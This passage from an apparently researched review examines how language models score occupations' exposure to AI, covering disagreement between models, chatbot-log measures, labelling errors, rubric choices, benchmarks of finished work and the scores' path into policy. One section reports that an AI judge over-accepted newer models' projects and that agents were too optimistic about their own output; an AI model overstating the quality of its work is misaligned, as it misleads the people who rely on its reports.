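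Henseke and colleagues call this use of the formula a heuristic. The formula was designed for repeated random draws, and the nine models are neither random draws nor a representative sample of all models. So the resulting confidence interval has no guaranteed chance of containing the true value, and it cannot account for errors the models share. It does show that the models disagree when a paper reports a single number, but readers still need the nine separate estimates.

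The researchers applied the method to British pay records and online job adverts. The table shows how outcomes in more exposed occupations changed after 2022 relative to less exposed ones, in log points per interquartile range of exposure (−0.020 means about 2% lower).

| Outcome | Combined estimate | Results from the nine models | Variance due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | −0.020 | All negative and significant | 5% |
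| New job adverts | −0.137 | All negative and significant | 92% |
| New job adverts, allowing for remote work | +0.094 (not significant) | Seven positive and significant, two slightly negative | 98% |

The pay estimate barely depends on which of the nine models scores the occupations, with all estimates between −0.018 and −0.023. The estimates all show that the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations narrowed, but this isn't evidence that AI lowered pay, because the gap had been narrowing since 2017, long before ChatGPT.

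A conclusion is not always fragile when disagreement between models accounts for a large share of the variance. In the first estimate for job adverts, all nine models gave the same sign. Disagreement accounts for most of the variance there because the data contain over a million combinations of occupation, area and quarter, which makes each model's own standard error tiny.

The result changed when the researchers allowed adverts for jobs that people can do from home to follow their own path over time. Exposure and scope for remote work are correlated at 0.82 across occupations, so by my arithmetic only about a third of the variation in exposure is left to tell their effects apart.

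The models disagreed much more about that remaining third. A researcher using GPT-4o's scores would have found no effect on job adverts (−0.008), while one using another model's scores would have found an increase of 0.167. Either could have published the result without knowing that a different model would have changed it.

### Does a narrower question produce more agreement?

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, found far more agreement between models. Their index measures how feasible it would be to train a model on each of 17,951 O*NET tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and receives a reward for good attempts. A task that requires a physical body scores zero. Every other task gets a mark from 1 to 10 on each of eight features, such as how easily someone can verify the result and how easily software can simulate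 the setting, and the average becomes a score from 0 to 100.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 each scored all the tasks. Their scores correlated at 0.965 to 0.971 for whole occupations and 0.868 to 0.898 for single tasks. The average occupation scored 33.1 with GLM-5.3, compared with 29.0 and 29.3 with the other two, a small difference next to the 3.6-fold one that Yin and colleagues found.

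Much of the agreement comes from the physical test. The models set about 44% of tasks to zero, and any two of them agreed on at least 93.6% of these decisions. If Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna had agreed only to this extent and scored the remaining tasks independently, their task scores would still have had a correlation of about 0.74. The actual correlation was 0.898, so they also agreed to some degree about digital tasks.

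Physical tasks can contribute much of the correlation between two indices. In a comparison with GPT-4's 2023 scores, the occupation-level correlation was 0.91 across all tasks, but it fell to 0.38 when Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink left out the tasks that failed the physical test.

Raters probably also agree more under the reinforcement-learning rubric because its question is narrower and asks about more concrete features. The 2023 rubric asks raters to imagine added software, and GPT-4 and people disagreed mostly about the class that depends on it. Henseke and colleagues found that the form of the question can matter more than the model. When they gave one model the original 2023 rubric, which asks for a single class, its ratings had an agreement of only 0.57 with its own ratings under their rubric, lower than the agreement between any two of the nine models.

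Detailed instructions alone do not seem to make models agree. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) gave seven freely available models news and research passages about each task, and made them break the task into parts before choosing a class. The question was still whether AI could halve the time a task takes, with or without extra software. The models' average scores ranged from 0.205 to 0.369.

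These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the question, because the models in the reinforcement-learning study were newer than those Yin and colleagues used, and averaging eight marks cancels some noise. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same three models the 2023 rubric.

Scores from a different country and task list also agree fairly well with the established ones. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, extracted 44,479 tasks from 752.6 million Chinese job adverts and scored how far a language model could take over each task. Their scores correlated with leading published exposure measures at 0.73 to 0.79. A single score per occupation can also hide wide variation within it. The average exposure of a "production worker" was about 0.17 in the lowest-paid adverts and 0.48 in the highest-paid ones, where the work was mostly quality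 documentation and coordination.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet compared their reinforcement-learning scores with the tasks that AI has taken over, so their three models could still share errors.

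## Measures built from chatbot logs, and the labelling inside them

Records of what people ask chatbots to do could show whether exposure scores pick out the right tasks. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have published statistics from their own records. Each company uses a language model to label the conversations, so the statistics can contain the same kinds of error as any other model-labelled dataset.

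### From a conversation to an occupation

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, began with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025). Claude assigns each conversation to one O*NET task. Using a separate prompt, Claude also labels how the user and the chatbot worked together. Each label counts as either automation, where the user hands the task over, or augmentation, where the two work on it together. The researchers add up the conversations for each task and group the tasks by occupation.

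Microsoft's *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used a much shorter list of labels, O*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which many occupations share. It applied them to about 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024.

GPT-4o first summarised what the user wanted and what the chatbot did, in the style of an O*NET activity. Software ranked all 332 activities by how similar in meaning they were to each summary. GPT-4o then went down the list in batches of 20 and decided whether each activity matched. For example, if a user asks for help with a faulty computer, the user's goal is "Resolve computer problems" and the chatbot's action is "Advise others on the design or use of technologies". The average conversation got about three labels for the goal and six for the action. In 40% of conversations, the two sets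 had no label in common.

An activity counts towards an occupation's score only if it makes up at least 0.05% of all activity in the logs. GPT-4o also labels whether Copilot completed the user's task and how much of the activity Copilot showed it could do. Suppose an occupation has two equally important activities. Copilot completes the first in 80% of conversations and can do at least a moderate part of it in 50%, so that activity scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The second falls below the 0.05% threshold and scores 0. The occupation's score is the average, 0.20.

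OpenAI's study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), also sorts conversations into work activities, but Tomlinson and colleagues note that it does not use them to score occupations.

### Agreement with human labels

Three of the Microsoft researchers labelled 195 conversations themselves, because the data were too sensitive for outside annotators. They tuned the prompts on 95 of these and kept the other 100 for a final test. The table shows the results of that test and of a later check of the completion labels on public conversations. The index in the last row uses the same scale as kappa.

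| What the raters judged | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an activity matches the conversation (kappa) | about 0.51 | about 0.40 |
| Whether the chatbot completed the task (kappa) | 0.25 | 0.12 and 0.29 |
| How much of the activity the chatbot could do (a related index) | 0.12 to 0.66 | 0 to 0.49 |

The researchers and the model gave the same answer on well over 90% of activities, but only because almost none of the activities match any given conversation. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the moderate kappas to unclear boundaries between activities, which leave many conversations with no clear right answer. OpenAI's study had the same difficulty on a similar task, where its two human annotators had a kappa of 0.27 with each other.

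The test also left most of the labels unchecked. GPT-4o labelled all 332 activities for each conversation, but the researchers judged only 20, all from the 100 that the software had ranked closest to GPT-4o's summary. They checked none of its decisions on the 232 ranked lower.

Labelling errors could matter because the threshold, 0.05%, is so low. A conversation with three goal labels adds a third of a conversation to each activity, so an activity passes the threshold if it appears in about 0.15% of conversations. If nobody used Copilot for an activity, but GPT-4o wrongly found it in two conversations out of every thousand, the activity would count as one that AI can help with. A test on 100 conversations can't detect error rates this small.

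Outside researchers cannot easily repeat the work, because the companies keep the conversations private. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company has begun a pilot with three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

### A conversation does not show the user's job

Most O*NET tasks combine an activity with the purpose it serves in one occupation. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a contract is preparing a legal document, but the conversation may contain only a request to edit some text. The model labelling the conversation is likely to choose a general label such as "Edit written materials or documents", so the conversation adds to the count for occupations that list editing as a task.

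*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that this editing label covers more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists the task. For the label to be right, those workers would have to average about seven times as many conversations as everyone else, all of them about editing.

Bick and colleagues compared the logs with a national survey of American workers, which they ran four times between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important activities O*NET lists for their occupation and asked which ones the worker did and which they used AI for. The ten most common tasks made up 22% of AI use in the survey but between 46% and 61% in the companies' logs. The tasks people used AI for also differed across the survey and the logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, with a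 correlation below 0.4 between any two of these sources.

Better labels would not remove all of this disagreement. Logs count conversations and the survey counts workers, so a programmer who opens 30 conversations a day has far more influence on the logs than on the survey. The survey also misses any use of AI for an activity outside the worker's ten. Even so, the logs and the survey cannot both be good measures of how AI use is spread across tasks.

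The list of labels and the threshold can also produce odd scores. Microsoft's measure gives baggage porters, bellhops and concierges 0.30, lawyers and judges 0.17, and legal support workers 0.06, the same as construction helpers. Legal support is mostly document work, so its low score probably means that specialised legal activities rarely reach 0.05% of the traffic on a free consumer chatbot. Concierges may score higher because people planning their own holidays have conversations that look like a concierge's work.

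### Anthropic's measure and its filter

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, an Anthropic report, combined Claude logs from August and November 2025 with the 2023 exposure scores. They call the result "observed exposure". It is meant to show how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude. Mouchel and colleagues write out the score for a single task:

task score = [at least 100 work-related observations] × [2023 beta score of at least 0.5] × automation factor

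Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The automation factor runs from 0.5, when all use is augmentation, to 1, when all use is automation. Suppose an occupation has three tasks that each take a third of the working time.

| Task | 2023 class | Observations | Use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting reports | E1 | 5,000 | All automation | 1 |
| Checking invoices | E2 | 60 | All automation | 0 |
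| Planning site visits | E0 | 20,000 | Half automation, half augmentation | 0 |

The occupation's observed exposure is 0.33. People use Claude most for planning site visits, but GPT-4 rated that task E0 in 2023, so its beta is 0 and the filter removes it. If the measure counted the task, the task would score 0.75 and the occupation 0.58.

Researchers therefore cannot use the measure to find tasks that GPT-4 wrongly rated as unexposed (E0). If they compare observed exposure with the 2023 scores, they will see no use of E0 tasks, even if the logs contain a lot of it.

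The logs can test the older scores before the filter is applied, and the scores do well at a coarse level. GPT-4 rated about 45% of tasks E0, and Anthropic found that only 3% of Claude use fell on them. But the threshold is so low that 3% is not negligible. Mouchel and colleagues put the threshold of 100 observations at about 0.0025% of traffic, which implies about four million observations in total. Three per cent of that is 120,000, enough to bring up to 1,200 more tasks over the threshold, compared with the roughly 1,290 that have a positive score now. The true number must be far smaller, because use is concentrated in a few tasks, but it could matter for some occupations.

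The 2023 scores are much worse at finer distinctions. Mouchel and colleagues took the tasks that GPT-4 rated as exposed and tested how well its labels ranked the ones people use Claude for above the others. The labels scored 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Microsoft's measure offers a fairer comparison because it does not use the 2023 scores. Across occupations, weighted by employment, it correlates at 0.73 with the human version of those scores. Much of that correlation may come from both measures placing office work above manual work.

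Some O*NET tasks have nearly the same wording, and Massenkoff and McCrory split the observations among them. If 400 observations are divided equally among four such tasks, each gets 100, exactly enough to count. With five tasks, each gets 80, and all five score zero if the threshold applies after the split. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involves judgement calls, and report that occupations keep nearly the same ranking under many alternatives. This suggests that the threshold and the weight on automation, among other choices, have little effect on the ranking, but all the alternatives use the same labelled conversations.

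### Estimates of how long tasks take

Massenkoff and McCrory combine task scores into an occupation's score by weighting each task by its share of working time. They used Claude to estimate these shares because O*NET does not record them. In the example above, if Claude's estimate for drafting reports were half of working time instead of a third, observed exposure would rise from 0.33 to 0.50 without any change in how people use AI.

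Worker surveys offer a partial check on such estimates. O*NET asks workers how often they do each task, and Mouchel and colleagues derive their weights from those answers instead of asking a model. But frequency is a poor guide to duration. A worker might have a five-minute task every workday and a four-hour task once a week. Weights based on frequency would give the daily task 83% of the total, although it takes only 9% of the time. Agreement with these weights would therefore only weakly confirm a model's estimates, and timing people at work would be a much better test.

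In a separate study of how people use its coding tool, Anthropic estimated the value of the typical task by comparing it with freelance job postings. The postings are evidence from outside the model, but a price is not a measure of how many hours the work takes.

### Who uses each platform

Chatbot logs leave out everyone who does not use the product. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American employment but 32% of conversations with the consumer version of Claude, and 52% of business use. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations. The usage shares come from the labels on the conversations, not from users' jobs, so a student who asks for help with code counts towards the computer occupations.

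Yin and Ogut tested how much the source of the logs matters for employment research. They ran the same regression on census survey records of American workers from 2015 to 2024, using each of ten exposure measures built from Claude or Copilot logs. The largest estimated change in employment after 2022 was 1.9 times the smallest. With the earliest consumer data from Claude, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points. With data from 14 months later, the fall was 0.22 points.

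The platform may not explain the whole difference, because five of the ten measures could be matched to only 66% of the workers. The paper also contradicts itself, describing all ten estimates as negative but reporting positive, statistically insignificant estimates for measures based on business use of Claude.

Yin and Ogut then adjusted the scores to match the workforce:

reweighted score = score ÷ (occupation's share of conversations / its share of employment)

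With this change, the estimate from Massenkoff and McCrory's measure shrank by 93%, from −0.139 to −0.010 percentage points, and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate from Copilot shrank by 42%, from −0.191 to −0.110, and remained significant. Yin and Ogut expected a smaller change for Copilot because its users more closely resemble the workforce as a whole.

A serious problem with the adjustment is that the new scores partly measure how many people do a job. Massenkoff and McCrory put computer programmers at 75% observed exposure. The computer group's share of conversations is about 9.4 times its share of employment, so the formula would cut a score of 0.75 to 0.08. For food preparation the ratio is about 0.08, so a job there with a score of 0.05 would rise to 0.63. After reweighting, the most exposed occupations were customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers,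 all very large occupations. The 93% fall is therefore good evidence that the estimate depends on who uses Claude, but weak evidence that the true relationship is close to zero.

Yin and Ogut treat the two figures as the ends of a range for the true relationship, which requires an assumption about how the tasks people bring to a chatbot differ from the rest of their work. Neither figure can be read as the effect of AI, because with six of the ten measures, employment in more exposed occupations was already trending differently from employment in less exposed ones before 2022.

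The choice of data also reverses the direction of a simpler comparison, between exposure and the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. A one-standard-deviation increase in Massenkoff and McCrory's measure is associated with projected growth 0.70 percentage points lower over the decade, or 0.38 points lower after reweighting. When Yin and Ogut replaced the measure with workers' reports of using AI at work, projected growth was 1.67 points higher.

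## Why the scores favour work that software can do

Suppose a nurse spends an hour assessing a patient, with 40 minutes at the bedside and 20 minutes writing up the findings. A chatbot that cuts the writing to five minutes saves a quarter of the hour. Under the 2023 rubric the whole task is E0, because the chatbot saves less than half the time. But a rater who sees only a one-line description may think mainly of the notes, where the saving is 75%, and choose E1 or E2.

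If language models often make this mistake, their exposure scores are biased towards the part of a job that software could handle. The scores give too little weight to whatever limits the rest, such as the need for someone to be in the room, for a client to trust the adviser, for work to happen in real time, or for a named person to answer for the result. The error would be small for a proofreader and large for a nurse or a trial lawyer.

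### Ratings from models told to find the bottleneck

Mouchel and colleagues tried to make these limits harder to overlook. They gave their seven models six survey facts about each occupation, such as how often its workers talk face to face and how much responsibility they have for other people's safety, in addition to the passages from news and research. Each model had to split a task into steps, then label the whole task by the steps that take most of the worker's time. The rubric described a 2026 chatbot that can browse the web and use ordinary office software but has no special connection to a company's own systems.

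In 2023, GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in the classes that need added software or image abilities (E2 and E3), while the seven newer models put between 12% and 24% there. Six of the seven labelled more tasks as directly exposed (E1) than GPT-4, which gave 13.5% that label. The models therefore disagree mostly about tasks that need software somebody would still have to build. GPT-4 and human raters had also disagreed about these tasks.

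GPT-4 had rated presenting a case to a jury, negotiating a union agreement and inspecting a building site as E2, but the new ratings put all three at E0. It had even rated announcing flight delays as E1. A chatbot can write the announcement quickly, but a flight attendant still has to make it.

| Occupation | 2023 score (GPT-4) | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
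| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The new scores in the table come from the calibrated index, a weighted average of the seven models' ratings. Mouchel and colleagues chose the weights to bring the average as close as possible to records of Claude use. Most tasks have no recorded use, so this favoured Qwen3, the model with the lowest ratings, which got half the weight. Part of each fall in the table therefore comes from the weighting. The average occupation scored 0.345 with GPT-4's labels, 0.297 with equal weights on the seven models, and 0.245 after calibration.

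The new score for court reporters, 0.21, may be too low. Speech-recognition software can draft a transcript of a hearing, so the score makes sense only if someone still has to sit in court and confirm that the transcript is accurate.

### Whether the lower ratings are better

The newer ratings also come from language models, and Mouchel and colleagues have no human labels to check them against. They prompted the models to use the survey facts to look for obstacles, so it is not surprising that the models found some.

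Mouchel and colleagues also ran the same seven models with the same rubric but without the passages, the survey facts or the step-by-step procedure. Without this material, the average task score rose from 0.311 to 0.465, and the number of American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 rose from 39.0 million to 69.0 million.

The models recognised physical work even without the extra material, scoring physical tasks 0.13 on average, compared with 0.06 when they had it. The published averages imply that the other tasks fell from about 0.71 to about 0.50. So the material mostly lowered the scores of desk work and face-to-face work, which fits the suspicion that models without such material overlook limits other than physical ones. The experiment cannot show which part of the material mattered, because the models received all of it or none.

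Pointing out the overlooked limits did not improve the ranking of tasks, which suggests that overlooking them was not the main fault. With the extra material, the equally weighted models' score for ranking tasks with recorded Claude use above the others fell from 0.813 to 0.797, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their score for ranking non-physical tasks above physical ones fell from 0.915 to 0.885. Results for whole occupations did improve, as the correlation with Anthropic's observed exposure rose from 0.602 to 0.662.

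The logs also provide a check on the individual label changes. The table shows the share of tasks with recorded Claude use, by GPT-4's label and the new one. It leaves out tasks GPT-4 rated E0 because Anthropic's filter sets their use to zero.

| GPT-4's label | New label E0 | New label E2 or E3 | New label E1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 29.6% |
| E2 | 12.5% | 13.6% | 26.2% |

Among the tasks that GPT-4 rated E1, people used Claude much less for those that the new index lowered. In the E2 row, the new index lowered 3,149 of GPT-4's 7,641 tasks to E0, but people used Claude for these almost as often as for the E2 tasks it left alone. The difference of 1.1 points is within the range of chance, even though Mouchel and colleagues had fitted the index to these logs. The logs therefore support raising tasks to E1 much better than lowering them from E2, where GPT-4's ratings were supposedly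 too high.

The bottleneck rule also has a weakness, because the step that takes most of the time is not always the one that stops software from doing the work. A manager's approval may take two minutes of a three-hour task. A model that follows the rule would label the task by the other 178 minutes.

### Credit for software that nobody has built

The beta score gives E2 and E3 tasks half credit. Mouchel and colleagues varied that credit and recalculated how many of about 130 million American workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5.

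| Credit for E2 and E3 tasks | 2023 scores | New models, equal weights | New models, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| One quarter | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| Half (the usual choice) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Three quarters | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

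With the 2023 scores, the share of workers counted as exposed rises from 4% to 57% as E2 tasks are given more credit, even though the labels stay the same. For example, suppose 20% of an occupation's tasks are E1, 70% are E2 and 10% are E0. Its score is 0.20 if E2 tasks get no credit, 0.375 if they get a quarter and 0.55 if they get half, so all its workers join the exposed group somewhere between a quarter and a half.

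Whether the new models seem more cautious than GPT-4 also depends on the credit. The calibrated index counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores when the credit is half or more, and more when it is a quarter or less.

For a score of what AI can do today, researchers could settle how much credit to give by checking whether the software for each task is now on sale and setting the credit to one or zero. Checking thousands of tasks would be a lot of work. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the credit, which is true of a score for long-run potential, since nobody can observe software that does not exist. Some of the credit has since become unnecessary, because the new models rated 18% of GPT-4's E2 tasks as E1. These are mostly research and document tasks that a 2026 chatbot can do by itself.

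### Work that models rate too low

Models also make the opposite mistake. Mouchel and colleagues matched 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use to their ratings, and the calibrated index put 304 of them (23.6%) at E0. The typical task among these 304 scored 0.91 on Anthropic's measure, where 1 means that people hand the task over completely.

Many of the 304 involve writing as part of a hands-on job, such as a critical care nurse documenting medical histories. Others include preparing and delivering chemistry lectures, and interviewing people while keeping track of their answers. A chatbot can produce the text each of these requires, but the rest of the work happens in front of other people.

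Both ratings could be right, as the nurse in the opening example shows. A nurse could use Claude for every set of notes and still save only a quarter of the time, so the task would get an E0 label despite heavy use. A zero on this index means that the rater found no way to halve the time, but many readers will wrongly take it to mean that AI is no use for the task.

Calibration made the problem worse. With equal weights, the seven models put 159 of the tasks used at E0, about half as many as after calibration, and all seven agreed on only 46. The shift towards low scores was strongest in low-paid work. Average exposure in the lowest-paid fifth of workers was 0.177 with the 2023 scores, 0.127 with equal weights and 0.086 after calibration. For the highest-paid fifth, it was 0.498, 0.493 and 0.418.

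The news passages may have contributed. They came from 47 English-language outlets, many of them business and technology publications, which report on AI in offices far more than on AI in kitchens or care homes. If the passages contain no report of AI in some kind of work, the model may wrongly rate AI as unable to help with it.

### What the task list leaves out

Even a perfect rater can score only the tasks that O*NET lists. Suppose a sales representative works ten hours, three of which go into keeping customers' goodwill in ways that no task statement describes. AI could speed up five hours, all spent on listed tasks. The occupation's score is then 5/7, or 0.71, when the true share is 0.50. Work that is easy to put into words is more likely to be listed, and it is also the kind of work that language models do best.

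Weighting an occupation's tasks equally adds to the distortion. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses O*NET's survey of how often workers do each task to estimate how they divide their effort. On average, an occupation's top three tasks account for about 31% of the work, though this estimate ignores how long each task takes.

Bouquet and Sheffi also estimated that the 2023 labels leave about 45% of labour input unexposed, but only 34% of labour cost. Most of the unexposed work is manual work or non-routine work with people.

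Models seem to have particular trouble identifying manual work that involves dealing with people. Bouquet and Sheffi had a language model sort every task into one of six kinds, then compared the resulting occupation scores with an established index. The model's scores explained 58% of the variation in the index for non-routine cognitive work, but only 6% for manual work that involves dealing with people. The model found none of the latter in 76% of the occupations. The cause could be the model, the task list or the rule that each task gets a single label, but a researcher who used these labels would see very little of this kind of work.

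Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to measure tacit knowledge by having language models rate about 19,000 O*NET tasks for it. The models also rated three other features, such as how much digital training data exists for the task. Occupations that scored higher on tacit knowledge paid more, while ratings of the other features tended to be lower where tacit knowledge was rated higher.

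That pattern is plausible, but if workers cannot put the knowledge into words, a one-line statement will not contain it, and the model has to guess from the kind of job. Schaal treats a correlation of 0.72 with the 2023 scores, and correlations above 0.8 between models, as evidence that labelling by AI is robust, but errors shared by all the models would produce the same correlations.

### Desk work in general

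Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, tested whether two leading scores measure anything beyond the mental content of a job. The two were GPT-4's 2023 score and the 2021 AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), which uses crowd workers' ratings of how AI applications relate to human abilities. The table shows correlations across 773 occupations.

| | Cognitive abilities | Manual abilities | Routine work |
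|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 2023 score | +0.70 | −0.83 | −0.30 |
| AIOE | +0.85 | −0.91 | −0.33 |

The two scores also correlate at 0.86, perhaps only because both separate mental from manual work. Their agreement may therefore not confirm either score, even though people and a language model produced them from different questions. More exposed occupations pay more on both scores, but the relationship between exposure and pay reversed when Rai compared occupations with similar cognitive content.

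Chatbots work with text, so any accurate score would rank an editor above a roofer, and a strong correlation with cognitive content is not in itself an error. But a researcher can be wrong to attribute a change in editors' jobs to AI, because interest rates or remote working may also have affected desk jobs differently from manual ones. The older score based on AI patents had a correlation of only 0.13 with cognitive content. Rai does not claim that the older score is a better measure of AI, and a score can avoid this problem by measuring something unrelated to today's chatbots.

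*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) compares AI exposure with working conditions. It combines 21 O*NET ratings of hazards, dirt, outdoor work, repetition and lack of autonomy into three groups, for 754 occupations that cover 92% of American employment. Occupations with higher exposure scored lower on all three groups, so the jobs that models rate as likely to be sped up by AI tend to be cleaner and safer.

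After Yu controlled for physical demands, required training and wages, the relationship with GPT-4's score was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the one with AIOE remained negative. The raw pattern in GPT-4's score therefore mostly reflects the fact that desk jobs are more comfortable. It also doesn't support the idea that highly exposed work is unpleasant work that people would gladly give up.

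### Ratings compared with finished work

Researchers can check some of the ratings by having AI do the work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations of AI output on over 3,000 O*NET tasks that involve text. People with experience of the job graded each output from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the output without edits as minimally sufficient, an 8 meant average quality, and a 9 meant superior quality.

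Across more than 40 models, about 60% of outputs got at least a 7. On tasks of three to four hours, the leading models improved from about 50% in mid-2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. These shares depend heavily on the standard used. For a four-hour task, the fitted curves for all models together imply that about 59% of outputs were at least minimally sufficient, 48% were at least average and 25% were superior. The exposure rubric requires equal quality, which is closer to "at least average" than to "minimally sufficient".

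Success rates did not follow the exposure rankings. They were lowest in legal work, at 47%, and highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 73%. Repair jobs have low exposure scores because most of the work is physical, but the few text tasks mechanics do may be simple. Legal occupations have high scores, and Mouchel and colleagues' index raised their average from 0.49 to 0.60. Lawyers may grade more strictly than mechanics, so the gap in grades may overstate the gap in quality. A draft that needs correcting would also count as a failure here, although it might save a lawyer half the time.

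Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks for which GPT-4 estimated a time saving of at least 10%, so their results cannot show whether it wrongly dismissed other tasks.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is a harder test, made up of 240 whole projects from professional freelancers in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human experts decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

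These rates are compatible with high exposure scores. A designer who gets a usable first version from AI in ten minutes might halve the time for a project that the AI could not finish alone. Readers of exposure scores often confuse "could halve the time" with "could do the job", and the results show how far apart the two are.

More recent tests at one employer, the research group Epoch AI, found a similar gap. Epoch graded models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is small, and its work is almost entirely digital.

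Performance tests, like the exposure scores, favour work that software can do. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that need physical work, direct contact with clients or evaluation over a long period. Mertens and colleagues tested only text. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that AI could do a digital job from start to finish. The tests measure how well AI does the part of the work that suits software, but not how much the need for presence or trust limits what it can do in the rest.

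### Models as judges of their own work

An exposure rating is partly a model's judgement of what models like itself can do. The Center for AI Safety tested a related ability when it built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge, an advanced AI agent, opened the finished files and decided whether a client would accept them. The researchers set its threshold to match human experts' judgements of work by four earlier models, then applied it to two newer ones.

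| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but accepted two to three times as many of the newer models' projects as people did. People must have rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and agents are still poor at using 3D software. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents were too optimistic about their own output, and that adding a second agent to criticise it improved the results.

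Most of the set-ups that Lyu and Thompson tested had the same weakness. The exposure scores have it too, as models agree much more on how jobs rank by exposure than on how exposed each job is.

Judging a finished project is easier in one respect than rating exposure, because the judge can look at the result. A model that rates an O*NET task has only the description and what it learned about AI in training. Researchers could test such ratings more directly by having a model predict from the descriptions which tasks it could complete to a worker's satisfaction, then having it do them. Mertens and colleagues already have graded outputs for thousands of tasks, so adding the predictions would take little extra work. Researchers would need to add the tasks that GPT-4 screened out, or the test would miss work that models wrongly predict they cannot do.

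## How the scores reach employment research and policy

Researchers have used GPT-4's 2023 task labels to study chatbot use in Denmark, pay and hours in Britain, and job adverts in 39 countries. *AI Exposure Scores*, a June 2026 paper, traces the use of the scores in these and other studies by universities, AI companies and governments. Its researchers work at Cohere Labs, the research arm of Cohere. Cohere sells AI models and competes with OpenAI, where most of the team that created the scores worked.

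The usual path starts with labels on individual tasks, which researchers average into a score for each occupation. Economists then attach the scores to employment records and run a regression. A think tank or committee quotes the result, and politicians repeat it. None of the steps after the averaging requires anyone to look at the labels again.

One of these paths leads to the US Senate through a study by Justin Heck and colleagues of how AI may change the routes into better jobs. According to *AI Exposure Scores*, the study did not use the 2023 scores directly but cited two others that did. One was Massenkoff and McCrory's report on observed exposure, which is zero for any task GPT-4 rated E0. The other was an index by Manning and colleagues that combines exposure with workers' capacity to adapt. In July, Heck (2026) testified about career pathways to a Senate subcommittee. Checking how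 far the argument depended on GPT-4's labels would require reading back through three layers of research.

The scores are also harder to use outside the United States because they use American occupation codes. The Danish researchers had to convert them to international codes and keep only the occupations that matched cleanly. Workers who prepare training data for AI companies, many of them in poorer countries, have no score at all because O*NET has no separate category for them.

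### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known employment study that uses the scores, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, draws on records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The main sample includes only firms present in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. About 30% of the records lack a job title, and the economists fill many of these gaps from the same worker's other records.

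They sort occupations into five groups by GPT-4's beta score. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers each set of occupations had at the start, the more exposed set had about 89 at the end and the less exposed set about 110. Newspapers report a 19% gap because 89 is 19% below 110.

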